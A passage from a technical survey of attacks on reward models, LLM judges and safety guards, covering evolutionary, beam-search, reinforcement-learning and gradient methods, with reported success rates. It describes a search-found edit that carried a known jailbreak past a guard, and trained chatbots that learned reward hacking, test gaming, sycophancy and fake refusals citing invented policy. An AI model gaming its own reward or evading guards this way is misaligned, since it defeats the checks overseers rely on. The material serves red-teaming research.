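| Long bullet points (TikTok ideas) | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 0.33, 0.18, 0.27 | Judge only |

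The result for long bullet points justifies using several rewriters. With only one, long bullet points would have looked like by far the largest bias in the study. The rewriters also had the most trouble adding this feature, which was present in 77% of the rewritten answers, compared with at least 92% for every other candidate.

"Hope this helps!" fails the criterion because the judge has no preference for or against it. But a reward model that adds almost a full point for a stock phrase is surely making an error, so the criterion misses features that are merely worthless. The advice to gather evidence has the opposite problem, because it meets the criterion on weak evidence. Two rewriters' pairs show a higher reward for it and two show that the judge prefers responses without it, but only one rewriter's pairs show both. Eight of the ten successful candidates seem the most secure because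 their effects are in the right direction on both measures with all three rewriters.

Some of the judge's verdicts are debatable. Suggesting professional help to someone who asks about chemtrails may be patronizing, but it is less clearly an error than using triple spaces. All the results come from one family of reward models and from prompts written by a language model, so they don't show how common such biases are elsewhere.

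### Does evolution beat best-of-n?

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues report evidence that evolution outperforms a flat best-of-n search. They compared three searches that each try 320 descriptions. The five-round search starts with 64 and adds four variations of each of 16 survivors in every later round. The three-round search adds eight variations per survivor instead. The flat search starts with 64, adds four variations of each before testing any, and then tests all 320 once.

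Counting the biases found would reward a search for finding the same one ten times in different words. The researchers therefore created a score that discounts repetition. They drop every feature whose J(A) is above a cutoff, sort the rest from highest to lowest R(A), and turn each description into a vector of length 1 that represents its meaning. The score is

Σ R(Aᵢ) · (1 − max over j < i of ⟨eᵢ, eⱼ⟩)

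where eᵢ is the vector for description i and ⟨eᵢ, eⱼ⟩ measures how similar two descriptions are. A feature with R = 2 adds only 0.2 to the total if a higher-ranked one is 0.9 similar to it, but 1.4 if the closest is 0.3 similar.

The five-round search did best overall, followed by the three-round search and the flat one. However, Wang and colleagues could run each search only once, and only six topics produced any features that passed the final checks. They say that firm conclusions would need more runs.

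Searches that propose equal numbers of candidates may also use unequal numbers of tokens. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) analysed 600 runs of three methods for evolving computer programs, on five tasks. Each evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because the prompt contains earlier programs. Independent sampling, which writes each program from scratch, used 4,000 to 6,000. At equal numbers of proposals, evolution therefore used about six times as many tokens. At equal numbers of tokens, it beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task. In the other three, all on a geometry problem about placing points in a triangle, it won by 23% to 28%.

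Evolution was still improving when the comparison ran out of independent samples, so the margins are lower bounds on its advantage. With a Gemini model writing the programs, that advantage averaged 30% on three of the tasks, compared with 7% across all five in the main experiment. But Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, also found that simpler methods can compete with evolution when every method gets $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat an evolutionary system called ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems. A method that shows the model randomly chosen earlier programs, without favouring the best, did so on six. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem.

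The cost objection is weaker for the search for reward model biases, because a description is one sentence and most of the money goes on testing it. Under the published settings, the five-round search tests descriptions on prompts at most 11,264 times, compared with 10,240 for the flat search. The five-round search also retests its survivors on new prompts each round, while the flat search picks its winners from a single batch of 32. Some of the five-round search's advantage may therefore come from more careful measurement instead of better ideas, but it's impossible to tell with one run per configuration.

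Oved and colleagues also removed programs that cheated their scorers, and these programs are useful evidence for anyone searching for exploits. In a task about scheduling 300 transactions, one method's best program scheduled only 3 and scored five times as high as the best independent sample. With the cheating programs removed, the method's advantage fell to 2%. Evolution had found an exploit that none of the independent samples matched, and it did so early and with few resources. The exploit then spread, and in the worst run the top 69 programs all used it. But only 3 of the 120 runs on this task ended with such a program as the winner, and none of the runs with the Gemini model did. These results suggest that evolution may be better at finding exploits than at finding good solutions, but the evidence is limited.

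### Planted biases and rare features

To check whether the search misses biases, Wang and colleagues planted some. They used one reward model as both the "reward model" and the "judge". The planted features were an opener such as "Sure", section headings, and lists. If an answer had the chosen feature, they added a bonus to its "reward model" score and subtracted the same amount from its "judge" score. They then added random noise to both scores. The test covers only the first step of the search, in which a language model looks at scored answers and proposes descriptions.

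The language model often proposed the right feature even when the bonus was tiny compared with the noise. But it might have guessed headings, lists and "Sure" without looking at the scores, and the researchers infer that it doesn't strictly propose features that separate high scorers from low ones. A more unusual planted feature would have been a harder test.

How often the feature appeared in the sampled answers mattered more. The model did best when a fair share of answers had it and a fair share didn't, and worse when almost none or almost all did. The exact curve is uncertain because each setting had only ten trials, but the model can't detect a feature that none of the answers have. Mutation therefore has to introduce rare features, which is a better argument for evolution than the single-run comparison. Wang and colleagues conclude that they probably haven't missed any obvious and widespread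 biases, but they don't treat the 13 topics with no finalists as free of bias.

### Evolving edits to a single input

The same approach can attack one decision at a time. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it against Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) describes Jev as taking in unstructured information and returning a decision with probabilities. Jev can estimate the probability that a statement is true, choose among options or rate something on a scale, so it can do the job of an LLM judge or a safety classifier, although it can't write text. The attacker controls part of the input and sees the probabilities, but has no access to the weights.

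The search needs a number that shows how close an edit came to success. For a choice among options, this number, called the loss, is

loss = P(most likely wrong option) − P(correct option)

and Jev is wrong when it is above 0. Suppose that Jev gives the correct option 0.70 and a wrong one 0.25, for a loss of −0.45. An edit that changes these to 0.50 and 0.45 still fails, but its loss of −0.05 marks it as promising.

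In each round, a language model (DeepSeek Flash) proposes up to 24 edits. Its prompt contains the question, the correct answer, usually a wrong answer to aim for, and the earlier edits with their losses. The search keeps the best edit so far and stops when Jev is wrong by a margin of 0.1 or the query budget runs out. The budget was 96 queries for edits that add background, opinions, arguments or commands, and between 64 and 1,024 for the other kinds. Every proposal starts again from the original text, and only the record of earlier edits and their losses carries over between rounds. The search is a minimal form of evolution, with one survivor and no recombination. For edits such as typos and reordered options, the researchers used simpler searches without a language model.

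The attacks took about 1.01 million queries on 862 questions, and 633,000 of these went on typos and other character edits. Before counting successes, Hu and colleagues had language models remove edits that changed the correct answer. The remaining attacks flipped 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions, while resending identical inputs produced errors 0.17% of the time. The kind of edit made an enormous difference:

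| Edit | Correct decisions flipped | Median queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Command to ignore the instructions | 92.0% | 24 |
| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2% | 24 |
| Irrelevant background | 67.4% | 24 |
| Typos and other character edits | 24.1% | 578 |
| Synonyms | 9.1% | 109 |
| Paraphrase of a sentence | 8.0% | 18 |
| New order of the options | 2.4% | 24 |

In one example, a customer asks how many disposable virtual cards they can make per day, and Jev must pick what a complete answer has to provide. It correctly picks the limit, with a confidence of 1.00. After the attacker appends an argument that the number of cards depends on the account balance, Jev picks the balance, with a confidence of about 0.96. Services often act on a decision only if its confidence is at least 0.8, but this wrong answer would have passed. Across all the attacks, 23.5% of the answers that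 passed this threshold were wrong.

The overall rate depends on the review of the edits, which removed 28% of them. Counting the removed edits as failures lowers the rate from 46.3% to 32.3%, which is still far above the rate for identical inputs. The reviewers were also fallible. On 52 edits, their verdicts agreed with Claude Opus 5.5's separate labels only 65% to 75% of the time.

Hu and colleagues measured how much the search adds on a sample of 465 combinations of question and edit type. A single proposal flipped 13.1% of decisions, and the full search flipped 43.2%. Attacks that finished within the first 24 queries, roughly one round, flipped 29.0%. About half of the improvement therefore came from having 24 tries instead of one, which best-of-n would also provide. The other half came after the losses had become available, but also after many more queries. The experiment didn't compare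 the search with the same number of independent proposals, so it can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of additional queries.

Finally, the researchers tried their edits on Agentgateway, an open-source proxy whose official guard uses Jev to screen messages to chatbots. The guard scores each message from 0 to 3 for jailbreaking, an attempt to make a chatbot drop its rules, and blocks anything that scores 2 or more. A well-known jailbreak prompt scored 2.5. One edit added an argument that the request concerned only the format of the answer and respected normal boundaries. The edited prompt kept every rule-breaking instruction but scored about 1.8 and got through in all three trials.

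## Beam search and reinforcement learning against a score

In the attack on Jev, a separate language model proposed each edit. Exploits can also come directly from a language model's next-token probabilities. Beam search follows the most likely continuations of a prompt and then checks which of them fool the scorer. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities by training the model on the scores until it routinely writes exploits.

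### Beam search over a judge's own predictions

A beam search builds text one token at a time and keeps a fixed number of partial strings, called the beam. At each step it extends every string in the beam with several likely tokens and keeps only the best extensions. Li and colleagues use one to find strings that make a judge accept a wrong answer, with the judge itself as the language model. For each judge and dataset, their method, AdvJudge-Zero, works as follows:

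1. Draw 50 questions with their known answers.
2. Show the judge only a question and the heading under which a solution normally appears, and take its 300 most likely next tokens.
3. Extend each of these with the judge's 200 most likely next tokens, which gives 60,000 two-token strings, and keep the 200 most likely overall.
4. Continue to a length of seven tokens, keeping 100, 50, 25, 10 and finally 5 strings.
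5. Insert every string kept at any length, 690 per question, into the full judging prompt as the entire answer, and compute F = z_No − z_Yes.
6. Keep the strings with F below 0, which the judge accepts. Rank them by the number of questions they work on, and break ties by the average F.

Generating the strings takes about 34,500 passes through the model, and checking them takes about as many. Both steps together take 30 to 40 minutes on one A100 GPU.

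The judge's verdicts don't affect which strings the beam search generates, whereas Zheng and colleagues' random search built on each change that helped. AdvJudge-Zero can therefore succeed only if exploits are common among the strings to which the judge assigns high probability. Li and colleagues call it "zero-seed" because it starts without example exploits, though the heading in step 2 and the beam widths still affect what it finds.

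Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the score at every token instead. Their method, REFORM, takes the k most likely next tokens from a language model and adds the one that maximizes

r(response so far + token) + α · log p(token)

where r is the reward for the unfinished response and α sets how much fluency counts. To find bad responses with high rewards, they use a language model trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write bad responses anyway. A reward model learns from complete responses, so its scores for fragments are only a rough guide.

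On two safety datasets, REFORM was better at finding good responses with undeservedly low scores than simpler methods (random edits and asking a language model to change a named attribute). It was only about as good as those methods at finding exploits, which are bad responses with undeservedly high scores, so using the score at every step does not guarantee finding more exploits.

### How often the strings work

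Li and colleagues tested six general-purpose judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on four datasets. In tests that replaced the whole answer with a string, the false-positive rate exceeded 90% for 22 of the 24 judge-dataset combinations. The exceptions were Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, at 69.3%, and Qwen2.5-7B on a dataset covering many subjects, at 79.5%.

These any-of-K rates count a question as flipped if at least one of K strings works on it, and K was often in the hundreds. Single strings did worse, with a median of 30.3%, although the best tenth each flipped more than 80%. For Llama-3.3-70B on the MATH dataset, Li and colleagues show how the rate grows with K, starting with the strings that worked on the most questions:

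| Number of strings | Questions flipped by at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32.7% |
| 10 | 61.5% |
| 70 | 71.0% |
| 936 (all) | 99.85% |

If ten strings each flipped 32.7% of questions independently, together they would flip 98%. The actual figure is much lower because the top strings mostly work on the same questions. The last 29 points come from hundreds of weaker strings that flip the remaining questions.

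The ten phrases that Zhao and colleagues picked by hand together flipped an average of 54% to 72% on three of the datasets, well below the search's results. But the search had far more strings. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, the ten phrases reached 68.0%, more than the search's top ten strings. In this case the search's advantage came from the number of strings, although ten strings chosen to complement one another might have done better.

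A string on its own is also an odd answer to a maths question. For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues took the known answer to a different question, put it in a phrase such as "Therefore, …", and appended a string. Averaged over the four datasets, the any-of-K rates were:

| Judge | String replaces the answer | String follows a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 86.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.6% | 27.5% |
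| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.6% | 3.5% |

The judges accepted at most 2% of these wrong answers when no string was appended, so the strings do have an effect. A likely reason for the drop is that "The final answer is:" gives the judge nothing to compare with the known answer, while "Therefore, 12" contradicts it. The strings for the general-purpose judges came from smaller pools, but that seems unlikely to explain such large differences. Most of these tests used only 50 questions per dataset. Omni-Judge was tested with strings found on other judges because its own predictions had yielded almost no exploits.

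### Would a model in training write these strings?

Li and colleagues are mainly concerned with reward hacking, so they ask whether a model in training could produce such strings by itself. They measure this with perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p over a string's tokens, where p is the probability a language model gives each token. If every token has a probability of 1/100, the perplexity is 100.

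For each question, they compared the lowest-perplexity string from the beam search with the lowest-perplexity string among 70 found by GCG, the gradient-based attack that Christian and colleagues used for longer strings. The beam search's strings had perplexities of 1 to 100, compared with 1 million to 100 million for GCG's.

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model writes. A three-token string with a perplexity of 10 has a probability of 10⁻³, so a model that writes 8,000 answers during training would begin about eight of them with it. With a perplexity of 10⁶, the probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and the string would practically never appear. A gradient-based attack can therefore reveal an error that training would be very unlikely to find.

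Taking the lowest value favours the larger pool, which usually came from beam search, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. The measurement gives little information about the odder strings in the pool, though. In one set of 265 strings found on Llama judges, 130 were ordinary fragments, such as a heading mark or "The final answer is:". Nearly all the others contained special markers that chat software uses to separate turns.

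Li and colleagues also trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on maths problems, using Qwen3-30B's verdicts as the reward and supplying no exploits. Over 20 runs, the judge accepted 13,190 wrong answers, of which 11,594 were empty. A few hundred others imitated chat formatting, like some of the strings from the beam search. Training therefore found some of the same exploits, but the beam search can't produce the most common one, the empty answer, because its shortest string has one token. A single run accounted for 43% of the accepted wrong answers.

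A judge that resists a list of known adversarial strings may still fail in training. Strings that the beam search had found on other judges fooled general-verifier less than 4% of the time on every dataset. But when Li and colleagues used general-verifier as the reward, all five training runs went wrong, and about half of the 8,000 answers in each run were wrong but accepted. The judge was filling in the missing answers to unfinished solutions and then approving them.

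### Learning from a score without its gradient

Reinforcement learning updates the attacking model's weights with gradients, so it may seem strange to call it a gradient-free search. But these are gradients of the attacker's own probabilities. Let π(y) be the probability that the attacker writes response y, and r(y) the score. The gradient of the expected score with respect to the attacker's weights is

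∇E[r(y)] = E[r(y) · ∇log π(y)]

We can derive this by writing the expected score as the sum of π(y)·r(y) over all responses and using the identity ∇π = π·∇log π. The right-hand side contains the score but not its derivative.

Suppose the attacker has one weight, θ, and writes response A with probability sigmoid(θ) and response B otherwise. At θ = 0, both have a probability of 0.5. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to θ is then 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If the scorer gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1, the expected gradient is the average of 3 × 0.5 and 1 × (−0.5), which is 0.5. The update therefore increases θ and makes A more likely, using only the two scores from the scorer.

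*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of such formulas, notes that this one works with black-box systems. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) adds that the score needn't be continuous. The drawback is a noisier estimate, because you can't tell from a single number which part of a response to change.

Practical methods reduce the noise by comparing responses to the same prompt. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the attacker writes several responses to each prompt, and the update replaces r(y) with

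(score − group average) / group standard deviation

Responses that score above their group's average become more likely, and the others become less likely. Subtracting the average also removes the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores for a prompt.

### Training a model to write gibberish

A language model normally writes fluent text, so reinforcement learning starts with fluent text and rarely gets to try anything else. Zhang and colleagues get around this with their Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA), which scrambles what the attacker writes before the reward model sees it:

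1. The attacker writes an ordinary response to a prompt.
2. A fixed mapping replaces each of its tokens with another.
3. The reward model scores the resulting text as an answer to the original prompt.
4. GRPO uses the score to update the probabilities of the tokens that the attacker originally wrote.

They tried two mappings. One is a fixed random shuffle of the vocabulary. If it turned "dog" into "Concat" and "the" into "]]", a story about a dog would become a string of code fragments. The other uses an attacker and a reward model with different tokenizers, so the same token number stands for different text in each. The attacker can therefore keep using its knowledge of which tokens go together, but the results are gibberish.

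Each training step used 64 prompts with 8 responses each, for a total of 512 scores. One pass through the 10,000 training prompts takes 80,000 scores. Zhang and colleagues then tested the attackers on 100 other prompts, again with 8 responses each. They attacked two versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. The table gives average rewards, with the share of responses that beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt in brackets:

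| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 (0%) | −7.94 (1%) |
| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 (100%) | +14.81 (92.9%) |
| TOMPA, different tokenizers | +33.64 (97.6%) | +16.86 (97.9%) |

Shuffling the vocabulary alone doesn't fool the reward model. Before training, responses with the shuffled vocabulary averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, well below random tokens, and only 1.1% outscored GPT-5's. After training, the lowest-scoring of each prompt's eight responses averaged +42.78 and the highest-scoring averaged +44.54. This narrow range suggests the attacker had settled on a small set of patterns.

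One test prompt was a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attacker's response repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with punctuation and scraps of several languages. The Llama-based reward model scored this response +43.75 and GPT-5's story +30.63.

Zhang and colleagues also examined how the reward depends on length, using the attack with different tokenizers on the Llama-based model. They truncated the responses at every multiple of 256 tokens and scored each truncated version. The shortest versions scored below zero, and none of up to 1,792 tokens reached the GPT-5 average. The average reward was about +7 at 1,792 tokens and above +30 at the full 2,048.

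They conclude that the effect depends on sequence length, but the ending may matter more. In training, the attacker received scores only for complete responses, and a reward model computes its score from its internal state at the end of the text. The last 256 tokens may therefore produce the effect. Scoring them on their own, or after ordinary text, would help settle this.

### Using a second reward model to find bad answers

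A readable response, unlike gibberish, may deserve its high score. Bukharin and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained a model on a reward model's score for three times as long as was useful. The trained model often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as excessive formatting.

Their attack, Adv-RM, looks for responses on which two reward models disagree. With both models' scores rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the attacker's reward is

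R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise

R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the second model's. T is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt, and the constant C penalizes responses that don't exceed T.

Bukharin and colleagues tried λ = 8, 10 and 12, so a low second score (R₂) raises the reward much more than a high first score (R₁). With λ = 10 and T = 0, a response with R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1 gets a reward of −8, while one with R₁ = 0.5 and R₂ = −3 gets 30.5. Adv-RM therefore searches for responses that score above average on the target and very low on the second model, while TOMPA searches for the highest score it can get.

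The assumption that disagreement indicates a bad response holds only when the disagreement is large. In a simulation with a known gold reward, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation among Adv-RM's responses (−0.70). The attack's success also depends on how its reward is designed. On training prompts, the full method succeeded 92.9% of the time by the strict criterion, which requires a very low gold reward. Success fell to 16.4% when the two models had equal weights, and to 0% without the threshold T, presumably because the attacker could then get the highest reward by writing text that both models score badly.

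Bukharin and colleagues then used an attacker with 8 billion parameters against three much larger reward models. According to the human annotators, the success rates were:

| Target | Adv-RM | TextFooler | Extended ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 19.6% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83.0% | 13.2% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 78.9% | 17.9% | 17.7% |

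LLM judges broadly agreed with the annotators about Adv-RM on the first and third targets, so the wide disagreement about the 70B model isn't typical.

The comparison with TextFooler isn't quite fair. TextFooler's synonyms are meant to preserve a text's meaning, but an attack here succeeds only if the response is actually worse. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that TextFooler wasn't designed for pairs of responses. TextFooler also tries only about a hundred variants of a response, while training an Adv-RM attacker takes 12 hours on 16 A100 processors. The method in the last column of the table is a better comparison because it also uses reinforcement learning, and it shows that most of the difference in results comes from the objective.

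Each target had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeat the prompt, and the 70B model gave them to long texts with nonsense in the middle. The 340B model rewarded responses without punctuation.

Bukharin and colleagues concede that Adv-RM will miss a bad response if both reward models overrate it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) consider this a serious gap, because reward models often learn the same biases from their training data. If both overrate flattery, for instance, their scores for a flattering answer won't diverge. TOMPA doesn't have this problem because it needs no second model, but it finds only exploits that are obvious to people.

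### Why the exploits look so different

AdvJudge-Zero finds short fragments, TOMPA finds long stretches of gibberish, and Adv-RM finds mostly readable but poor answers. These differences probably come more from the searches than from the scorers. AdvJudge-Zero tries only strings of up to seven tokens that the judge is likely to generate. TOMPA scrambles all its text and doesn't limit how far the attacker can move from its original behaviour. Adv-RM starts from an ordinary chatbot and doesn't scramble the text, so its responses stay mostly readable. A single scorer could have all three weaknesses, and each search would reveal only one.

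Developers often restrain reinforcement learning with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. Beigi and colleagues use one to keep an attacker's text plausible, and they also measured its effect on ordinary training of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Behaviour | Before training | Trained without penalty | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% |
| Average response length | 142 tokens | 341 tokens | 261 tokens |
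| Gaming the tests in coding tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% |

Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees. The penalty reduced all three behaviours but left them far above their starting levels. This makes sense because the original model is quite likely to agree with a user or write at length, so the penalty for doing so is small. Gibberish would incur a large penalty because the original model is very unlikely to produce it.

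Training against a judge can also produce elaborate, readable exploits without anyone designing an attack. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, and then used them to train chatbots. When the small judges scored responses without reasoning first, the chatbots eventually got nearly perfect scores from them but poor ones from gpt-oss-120b, which is ordinary reward hacking. When the small judges reasoned first, the chatbots' scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly.

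This looked like success until Liu and colleagues read the answers of a chatbot based on Llama-3.1-8B. When a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to succeed, the chatbot refused, claiming that platform policy forbids writing text. It then marked the end of its response, added a note that it had correctly refused, and quoted an invented policy banning that request. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its answers and found the same strategy throughout. Ordinary training had found a trick similar to the fake layout that Zheng and colleagues wrote by hand to fool a judge. Liu and colleagues repeatedly changed gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the trick, but it still gave these refusals high scores.

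## Gradient and gradient-free attacks on the same scorer

Most of the searches described so far don't use the scorer's gradient, although many of the scorers they attacked have public weights. Anyone with the weights can compute the gradient and use it to estimate the effect of every possible word change at once, which makes exploits easier to find against some models. But in the most direct comparison on reward models, a search that took its edits from a small language model succeeded slightly more often than one that took them from the gradient, and in about half as many steps.

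### How gradient attacks choose swaps

A scorer first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers set by training. Tokens are discrete, but the score varies smoothly with the numbers in an embedding, so one can compute its derivative with respect to each of them. For one position in the text, these derivatives make up the gradient, g. If the current token has the embedding e_old and a possible replacement has e_new, then

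estimated change in score = (e_new − e_old) · g

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), which uses the method to make a model's answers less useful for training a copy, gives the formula in this form.

The idea comes from *HotFlip*, by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), who applied it to single characters. They attacked a classifier that sorts news into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in an article about the township of Soweto changed the classifier's label from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%.

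Gradient attacks are attractive mainly because they need little compute. One forward and one backward pass through the scorer give an estimate of the effect of every swap at every position. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a response of 100 tokens has 12.8 million possible swaps. Testing them all at 10,000 scores per second would take 21 minutes, and the search would have to repeat this after every swap. To combine several changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues use a beam search that recomputes the gradient after each change and ranks candidates by the sum of the estimates, without checking each candidate's real effect.

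Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the attack that found the bold "LIFE." for Christian and colleagues, adds such a check. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, designed it to make chatbots comply with harmful requests, but the procedure works for any score with a gradient:

1. Compute the gradient at every position of a string of fixed length.
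2. For each position, shortlist the k tokens with the best estimated effect.
3. Draw a random batch of swaps from the shortlists.
4. Make each swap separately and compute the real score.
5. Keep the best one and return to step 1.

GCG needs the gradient only to build its shortlists of candidate swaps. Without the shortlists, it would be much like Zheng and colleagues' random search against LLM judges. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's computed gradient with a predicted one and leaves the other steps unchanged. The prediction doesn't have to be exact, because the method still uses the real loss to choose which swap to keep.

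### When the estimate ranks swaps wrongly

A gradient describes very small changes, but replacing a token is a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that an embedding has only two numbers, x and y, and that with the rest of the text held fixed the score is

r = 2x − x² + y²

The current token is at (0, 0), where the score is 0. The derivatives are 2 − 2x and 2y, so the gradient there is (2, 0). There are two possible replacements:

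| Replacement | Estimated change | Real change |
|---|---|---|
| Token A, at (3, 0) | 3 × 2 + 0 × 0 = +6 | 6 − 9 = −3 |
| Token B, at (0, 2) | 0 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 0 | +4 |

The estimate ranks A far above B, but A lowers the score and B raises it. The error comes from the squared terms, which hardly matter close to the starting point. A step of 0.01 towards A would raise the score by 0.0199, almost exactly the 0.02 that the gradient predicts, but an attacker can't take that step because there is no token at (0.01, 0). This is less of a problem with image classifiers, because an attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly.

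GCG would reject A after computing its actual score. It would find B only if B were on the shortlist, where a token with an estimate of 0 ranks below every token with a positive estimate. Computing actual scores therefore filters out tokens that the gradient overrates, but can't recover tokens left off the shortlist because the gradient underrates them.

*ADAPT* (2026), which searches for prompts that activate chosen features inside a language model, measured how common such errors are. GCG tries only tokens from a shortlist ranked by the gradient. The swaps that helped were spread almost evenly across those ranks, so a token's place on the shortlist gave little indication of whether it would help.

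The researchers then checked how the gradient ranked helpful swaps that a gradient-free method had proposed. These swaps were overrepresented among the top ranks, so the gradient does carry some information, but many others had middling ranks. The estimate favoured certain common tokens and consistently undervalued others. The measurements used a different kind of objective from a reward model's score, but the gradient estimate is the same.

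### Flat gradients and fixed lengths

A gradient can also be useless because the score is flat. A YES or NO verdict is an extreme case, since a tiny change to an embedding almost never alters it. An attacker with the weights can instead differentiate the gap F between the two logits. This is harder when the judge reasons before giving its verdict, because the verdict then depends on the words it generates along the way, and ordinary derivatives don't pass through the choice of one word over another.

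When a guard's probability is close to 1, gradient-based estimates become tiny but keep the same ranking, unless the computer rounds them to 0. For example, if p(unsafe) is 0.9999, the derivative of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), or about 0.0001, and every estimate is multiplied by this same factor.

Swaps also cannot change the number of tokens. Ebrahimi and colleagues allow insertions and deletions too, treating each as a series of swaps that shifts every later character in the word by one place. About 80% of the edits their attack chose were plain swaps. They left insertions and deletions out of their training experiments because these take up to n times as long to generate, where n is the maximum length of a word. In GCG, the attacker sets the string's length in advance, and swaps at a fixed length cannot produce the empty answers that fooled the judge in Li and colleagues' training runs.

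Finally, nothing in the formula favours readable text, as the very high perplexities of GCG's strings showed.

### Gradient masking in image classifiers

Gradient masking occurs when a model has adversarial examples but its gradients are not useful for finding them. It misled researchers on image classifiers for years. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unusable. Attacks designed around these problems broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

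A black-box attack that outperforms an attack with full access to the model is a warning sign. Anyone with full access could also run the black-box attack, so this result suggests that the gradient attack is failing, not that the model is safe.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a gradient-free attack that recolours random squares of an image and keeps the changes that help. On one classifier of handwritten digits trained to resist attacks, a single run of it left 2.4% of images correctly classified, compared with 36.0% for a gradient attack with 100 restarts.

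With much more computation, the gradient attack sometimes found nearly as many errors as the gradient-free one. On another defended digit classifier, a single run of the gradient attack left accuracy at 70.6%, but 10,000 restarts lowered it to 5.0%, close to the 2.6% that Square Attack reached.

The warning sign is harder to interpret with text. A gradient attack on a scorer may do worse than a black-box attack because of gradient masking, or because a token swap is too large a step for even a correct gradient to predict the change in score.

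### One beam search with three sources of edits

Tamber and colleagues made the comparison by running the same beam search with different edits. The search keeps 16 versions of a text and makes 16 variants of each, so it computes 256 scores per step. It then keeps the best 16 texts, of which up to 8 can come from the previous step. It continues for up to 512 steps, or 131,072 scores per text. The edits come from one of three sources:

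- Simple string edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words, without any guidance.
- Gradient-guided swaps use the HotFlip estimate to propose replacement tokens.
- Masked-model swaps hide a word or token and ask ModernBERT-large, a language model trained to fill in gaps, for replacements that fit the context.

The study's main reward model is based on Llama-3.2-3B. Each attack was tested on 100 prompts with three rejected responses each, for a total of 300 attempts to make a rejected response outscore the chosen one.

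Tamber and colleagues also attacked two kinds of search-engine model, which rate how relevant a passage is to a query. A retriever turns the query and the passage into separate vectors and compares them, while a reranker reads both together. Here the attack had to make an irrelevant passage rank first. The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps in brackets:

| Model | Simple string edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps |
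|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 99.7% (62.7) | 100% (16.2) | 100% (33.9) |
| Reranker | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (61.8) | 93.8% (87.6) |
| Reward model | 93.3% (97.9) | 95.3% (93.8) | 99.3% (48.6) |

The gradient clearly helps in attacks on the retriever and the reranker, but on the reward model it is barely better than random typos and worse than the masked model's suggestions. By the image researchers' standard, this is a warning sign about the gradient attack, because an attacker with the weights could have made random typos too.

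The averages count each failed attack as 512 steps. Without the failures, they are about 73 steps for gradient-guided swaps, 68 for string edits and 45 for masked-model swaps, so the masked model's lead shrinks but remains. The difference in success rates is less impressive, at 286 versus 298 of 300 attempts (95.3% and 99.3%).

The number of steps an attack takes doesn't measure its computing time. The gradient attack needs backward passes and used the most computing time of any test in the study, about 24 hours on one H100 processor for each reward model. The masked-model attack needs a second model to propose the words.

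### Why readable edits might do better

The examples in the paper suggest a reason for the difference between the models. For the query "is caffeine an narcotic", the search had to promote a passage about trees, and the reranker put it first after 127 gradient-guided swaps. The edited half was a jumble in several languages, but it contained fragments such as "juana" and "cafe". Such fragments may affect a relevance score even if the text around them makes no sense.

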